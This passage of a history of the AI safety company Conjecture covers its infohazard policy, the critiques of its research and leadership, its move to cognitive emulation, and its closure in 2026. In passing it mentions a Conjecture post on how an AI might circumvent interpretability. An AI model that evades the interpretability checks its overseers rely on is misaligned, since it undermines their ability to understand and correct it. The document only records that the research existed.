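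On the LessWrong copy of Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, a commenter from Lightcone, the team that runs the site, warned that unanimous decisions are slow and that outside reviewers take months over what should take days. The commenter suggested that Leahy answer some requests the same day, and that a second person know all the secrets so that he could discuss the company's whole strategy with someone. Another reader noted that a secret became harder to release as more people knew it, since each of them had a veto. By Conjecture's own arithmetic, the secrets known to the most people are also the most likely to leak.

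### Whether others adopted it

Four months later, in *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), Conjecture reported that many people and organisations had voiced support for the policy. No other organisation had publicly committed to a similar policy, and Conjecture knew of only one that had adopted one privately. The company did not say how many of its projects were secret or whether anything had leaked. It promised to publish its other research faster and in rougher form because it wanted more outside criticism.

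Orthogonal, a new nonprofit that worked on the mathematical foundations of alignment, came closest to publicly adopting Conjecture's policy, in April 2023. Its founder, Tamsin Leake, called Conjecture's document "a sensible precedent" for sharing information internally, and used Yudkowsky's word "exfohazard". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said around the same time that it weighed each publication case by case and had a formal infohazard review for difficult ones. It declined to discuss in detail what it considered safe to publish.

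No other organisation appears to have published a policy as detailed as Conjecture's by 2026. One observer of the AI companies first took Anthropic's silence as a bad sign, but later decided that such silence was often reasonable, because a company that publishes a good policy gets little credit for it and gives hostile readers something to misinterpret.

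## Criticism of Conjecture and the end of the company

In November 2022 Leahy, Black, Alfour and their colleague Chris Scammell published a review of Conjecture's first eight months. The company had raised about $10 million and grown to about twenty people, but its leaders thought its research had been weak. Other alignment researchers liked "Simulators" best of the company's publications. This essay, written by two people under the name janus, developed the company's idea of language models as simulators. The leaders concluded that they had invested too much in it, because experienced researchers already had their own intuitions about such models and did not find the framing helpful.

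Another project, the "polytope lens", tried to explain a network through the regions of its input where it behaves linearly, rather than through single neurons. According to the alignment researcher Marius Hobbhahn, Conjecture was unhappy with the speed and quality of this work. It switched to sprints of about two weeks, each ending in a preliminary report. The leaders also thought they had spent too much effort on polish. Shimi's incubator for new researchers also seems to have missed its goals, and he moved on to other projects.

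The company then turned to cognitive emulation (CoEm), which Leahy and Alfour presented in 2023 as a "naive" safety proposal. They wanted to build AI with known limits that reaches its answers by steps a person could follow, rather than AI that gives good answers for reasons nobody understands. For example, an ordinary language model asked to review a contract returns a verdict. A CoEm system would work through the contract one clause at a time, as a lawyer might, so that a person could inspect each step and find the one that went wrong.

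Leahy had also come to distrust some of the research that CoEm replaced. In a talk at MIT in March 2023, which he later posted on LessWrong, he argued that mechanistic interpretability, one of Conjecture's early specialities, would probably be dangerous on balance by default. Many of Conjecture's interpretability researchers left after the change of direction. The two people who wrote "Simulators" had already left.

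### The Omega critique

In June 2023 an anonymous group calling itself Omega published a long assessment of Conjecture in its series *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. The group recommended most other AI safety organisations over Conjecture as places to work, and advised funders to give Conjecture no more money until the company had dealt with the group's concerns.

Omega had sent Conjecture a draft and published the company's reply in full. Conjecture's leaders called the draft a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. They complained that most of it came from confidential discussions in August 2022 with FTX's charitable fund and about 15 people who helped to distribute its money. Omega denied this and said more than 90 per cent of it was based on public information and their own impressions, but they removed two details that might have come from those discussions.

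Hobbhahn, who had never worked at Conjecture but knew people who had, wrote the most detailed defence. He had his own criticisms, including of Leahy's leadership style and CoEm, but he mainly objected that Omega made many specific claims with more confidence than outsiders could justify, and that some were out of date.

### The research and the people doing it

Omega judged most of Conjecture's public research to be of low quality. They thought all of the company's work combined would fall short of a workshop paper, the kind researchers present at a conference's smaller side meetings. They said the posts had unstated assumptions, cherry-picked evidence and no indication of how confident readers should be. "Simulators", for example, ended with the speculation that a large enough model playing a superintelligent character would be superintelligent, with no rigorous argument or experiment to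 support it. Omega preferred the work of Redwood Research, which had developed a way to test an explanation of a network by replacing activity that the explanation treats as irrelevant.

Conjecture's leaders agreed that the output had been weak, but objected that Omega had ignored the company's current direction. Omega replied that there was little to engage with, since Conjecture was withholding details of CoEm under its infohazard policy. Others had the same difficulty. A post by Orpheus16 and NicholasKees, listed in LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* index, consists of questions about CoEm. Conjecture may have had good reasons for secrecy, but it meant that outsiders could judge only the company's old research.

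Hobbhahn thought Omega had judged Conjecture's research by the wrong standard. Conjecture had labelled many of its posts as preliminary, and he was glad that alignment researchers shared unfinished work. The company was also trying many ideas that were unlikely to work, in the hope that one would succeed, so he expected most of the early results to be unimpressive. He rated some of them more highly than Omega did. He wrote that "Simulators" had helped a lot of people, and that Conjecture's work on sparse coding and on the structure of weight matrices had led several independent researchers he knew to change direction.

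Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that calling research a long shot does not give funders a reason to expect this particular team to succeed. Omega added that $10 million and twenty people were a lot to commit to speculative research, but counted the effect on independent researchers in Conjecture's favour.

A commenter who considered Leahy a colleague found the criticism of his character unconvincing but was unimpressed by Conjecture's research. The commenter thought only a few posts had reached the expected standard, including one on the polytope lens and one on how an AI might circumvent interpretability. The commenter did not know whether the cause was Conjecture's secrecy, its youth or the difficulty of the subject, and saw little in its public work to justify recommending the company.

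Later events support Hobbhahn on one point. In late 2022 a Conjecture team led by Lee Sharkey published early results on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that these features are easier to understand than neurons. Over the next two years Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published research using the method. Beren Millidge, the former employee who criticised strong secrecy norms, claimed in *Intellectual Progress in 2025* (2026) to have "helped start the SAE boom". He is describing his own role, but his claim fits the dates. Conjecture gained little from the method's success, because it had moved on to CoEm and Sharkey had left.

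Omega attributed the weak research partly to inexperience. Leahy had an undergraduate degree in computer science and had worked professionally in machine learning for two years. Alfour had managed more than 30 people at a company that developed core software for the Tezos cryptocurrency, but that work was not alignment research. Omega contrasted them with Paul Christiano, who had helped develop a way of training AI on human preferences before founding the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

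Hobbhahn replied that good research is hard, and that a new team's response to early failures reveals more than the failures do. He thought Conjecture had responded sensibly by working faster and looking for something better. He also disputed Omega's claim that Conjecture was ten times the size of ARC's three-person theory team. He said that only about eight people had worked on the public research, and not all of the time, so he estimated that Conjecture's team was two to four times the size of ARC's. This estimate makes the output look less poor for the effort, but it does not make up for the lack of senior researchers.

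The two sides also disagreed about what a newcomer would learn at Conjecture. Omega thought its few experienced people were too busy to teach. Current and former staff told Hobbhahn that working there was better preparation for a career in alignment than working on an ordinary engineering team at Google.

### Investors, products and growth

Omega doubted that Conjecture could satisfy its investors and still put safety first. The founders controlled most of the votes, but venture capitalists owned about a third of the company, and Omega believed that many of these investors cared little about alignment. Omega estimated that a third of the staff worked on products. Conjecture's first product, Verbalize, transcribed speech, and Omega found it easy to use but no more powerful than free alternatives.

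By Omega's argument, Conjecture's success might have been more dangerous than its failure. If Conjecture found a profitable product, a competitor could copy it and run it on a stronger model. Conjecture would then have to train stronger models, which would add to the race, or rent them from a rival, which would help fund it. Leahy's assurance in 2022 that existing models could support any number of profitable products does not answer this objection, because customers can switch to a product built on a better model.

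Omega suggested that the founders agree in advance to give their votes to an independent board if investment passed a set amount or AGI seemed close. They would keep their financial stake. This promise would have partly answered the questions about control that Leahy had left open in 2022.

Hobbhahn thought the investors he knew of were sympathetic by the standards of venture capital, and he had heard from staff that Leahy was very direct with investors about wanting to reduce the risk of extinction. Shah thought it reasonable to assume that venture capitalists want profit unless someone shows otherwise. Omega pointed to Nat Friedman, who had expressed scepticism about AI safety and whose strong support for open source made him an odd match for a company with a secrecy policy. Neither Omega nor Hobbhahn could disclose all their evidence.

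Conjecture's leaders thought Omega was blaming the wrong people. They wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they had always wanted to, not because investors demanded it. Even if that is true of those three, Conjecture could still have faced commercial pressure. Omega agreed that Conjecture had contributed far less to the race than OpenAI or Anthropic.

Omega saw EleutherAI as a warning, because it had also grown quickly with help from backers who had other priorities. CoreWeave supplied EleutherAI's chips and later sold access to the group's models. Emad Mostaque, the founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, was active on EleutherAI's Discord server and recruited much of his first team there. In February 2023 he said that EleutherAI had "basically split into two", with the people working on capabilities at Stability and those working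 on alignment at Conjecture. Trazzi's estimates did not list this downside of EleutherAI separately. Omega also acknowledged that alignment researchers outside the group had made good use of GPT-J.

Omega also thought Conjecture had hired too fast. Start-ups usually stay small until they have a product people want, and Omega thought a research company should stay small until it has a promising agenda, because otherwise managing people takes up too much time and staff start defending their own projects. As Omega understood it, Conjecture believed that a bigger team could test more ideas and so improve faster. Conjecture's growth slowed in 2023, after it largely failed to raise money from investors linked to effective altruism. Omega advised it to stop hiring junior staff and consider shrinking.

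Hobbhahn objected that outsiders seldom know enough to tell a company whom to hire. Omega thought growth would make it harder for Conjecture to change direction. The company had managed to do so with about twenty people, but it lost many of its interpretability researchers in the process.

### Leahy's public statements

Omega also questioned whether people could rely on what Leahy said. In June 2019 Leahy said he would not release his copy of GPT-2, but he published it that November, a week after OpenAI released the original. In 2021 he argued for releasing large models, but in 2022 he introduced one of the strictest secrecy policies at any AI company. Omega did not trust the policy to last, because Leahy or a majority of the owners could overturn it.

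Omega also criticised Leahy's original claim to have replicated GPT-2. He later admitted that his evaluation code was faulty, that he had mixed training and test data, and that he had tested the model only halfway through training. Omega took these mistakes as a sign of carelessness, but gave him credit for admitting them and thought even a partial replication was impressive for an undergraduate.

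Conjecture's leaders complained that Omega had treated mistakes Leahy admitted publicly as evidence of low integrity. They also thought it unfair to call the release of small models rash when Omega found his arguments for it plausible. The record supports them on honesty, since Leahy announced each change and gave reasons. Publishing the GPT-2 copy once the original was available also fit his view that the danger lay in being first. Omega had better grounds for doubting that the secrecy policy would last, because Leahy had publicly changed his mind before and might do so again.

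A more serious claim was that Leahy described the company differently to different people. According to Omega, an experienced safety researcher remembered him saying he would tell investors that Conjecture was very interested in products, when its main focus was safety. Omega had also heard that the company exaggerated its standing among safety researchers when it spoke to governments. Omega's sources had asked for confidentiality, which Omega acknowledged made the claims hard for Conjecture to answer.

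When Hobbhahn said he had heard the opposite about the investors, Omega clarified that Leahy's pitch gave the impression that products came first, not that he had hidden his interest in alignment. Leahy had explained publicly in April 2022 that the products were meant to fund alignment research, so any investor who looked could have found out. Companies that do both product and safety work commonly emphasise products to investors and safety to researchers. Nobody has published the conversations that would show whether Leahy went further than that.

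Omega had softened the draft's tone before publication, especially about Leahy, in response to Conjecture's reply. Within days of publishing the critique, they added the section on the staff's research record and encouraged readers to ask other people about the claims of misrepresentation. They conceded that Conjecture might be the best choice for a few people who were excited by CoEm, needed little mentoring and could resist pressure to work on capabilities, but kept their other main recommendations. After a discussion with Shah, Hobbhahn accepted that it was appropriate to advise people against working at Conjecture, though he would have worded the advice differently.

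### From products to campaigning

Omega was glad that Leahy's work with journalists and politicians was making more people aware of the risks of AI, but worried that alarmist messages would discredit the subject and damage other groups' relationships with officials. One of their main recommendations was that Conjecture take more care in dealing with policymakers and other important contacts, and describe its own standing accurately. Conjecture's leaders replied that anyone who wanted to slow the AI race should push for a ban on developing superintelligence. They also pointed out that no leader of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic had signed the open letter calling for a pause.

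Leahy spent more and more of his effort on this argument. In a LessWrong essay, he and Alfour criticised people who told him privately that they would like AGI progress to stop but pursued some other strategy. In 2024 Leahy, Alfour, Scammell, Shimi and Andrea Miotti published *The Compendium*, which sets out at length their case about the race to AGI and how to avoid a catastrophe.

The company continued to look for a commercial use for its ideas. Its roadmap "for 2025 and beyond", whose title listed "carcinogenic complexity", "software senescence" and "cognitive provenance", treated AI largely as a software engineering problem. In it, the company argued that the industry's current path would not deliver on AI's potential. This approach differed greatly from the interpretability research of 2022, but it kept CoEm's aim of building systems that people can understand.

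In March 2026 Leahy announced in an essay on his website, "Conjecture: A Retrospective", that the project was ending. He had been its chief executive throughout. He joined ControlAI, which he had previously advised, as its US Director.

Omega was right to expect major changes of direction and to doubt that CoEm would be easy to carry out. Conjecture closed without making CoEm a serious rival to the usual way of building AI. But most start-ups fail, including well-run ones, so the closure is weak evidence for Omega's more specific criticisms of the research, the hiring or Leahy himself.

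Omega's main fear about the business did not come true. They had thought Conjecture was likely to get stuck on its products and turn to training larger language models, adding to the competition to build the most powerful ones. Conjecture never became one of the companies competing to do this. The founders' control may have helped, or the company may never have had enough money to compete. When it closed, its chief executive went to work for an organisation that wants to ban this competition.

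ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, Leahy posted about it on LessWrong the same day, describing it as the first American bill to propose such a ban. In another post he argued against people who would rather build a "safe" superintelligence, including a fully autonomous, "god-like" one that is supposedly safe because of what it loves. He also discussed a ban in *Episode 960* of the Modern CTO Podcast, which presented it as possibly the safest course while nobody understands superintelligence.
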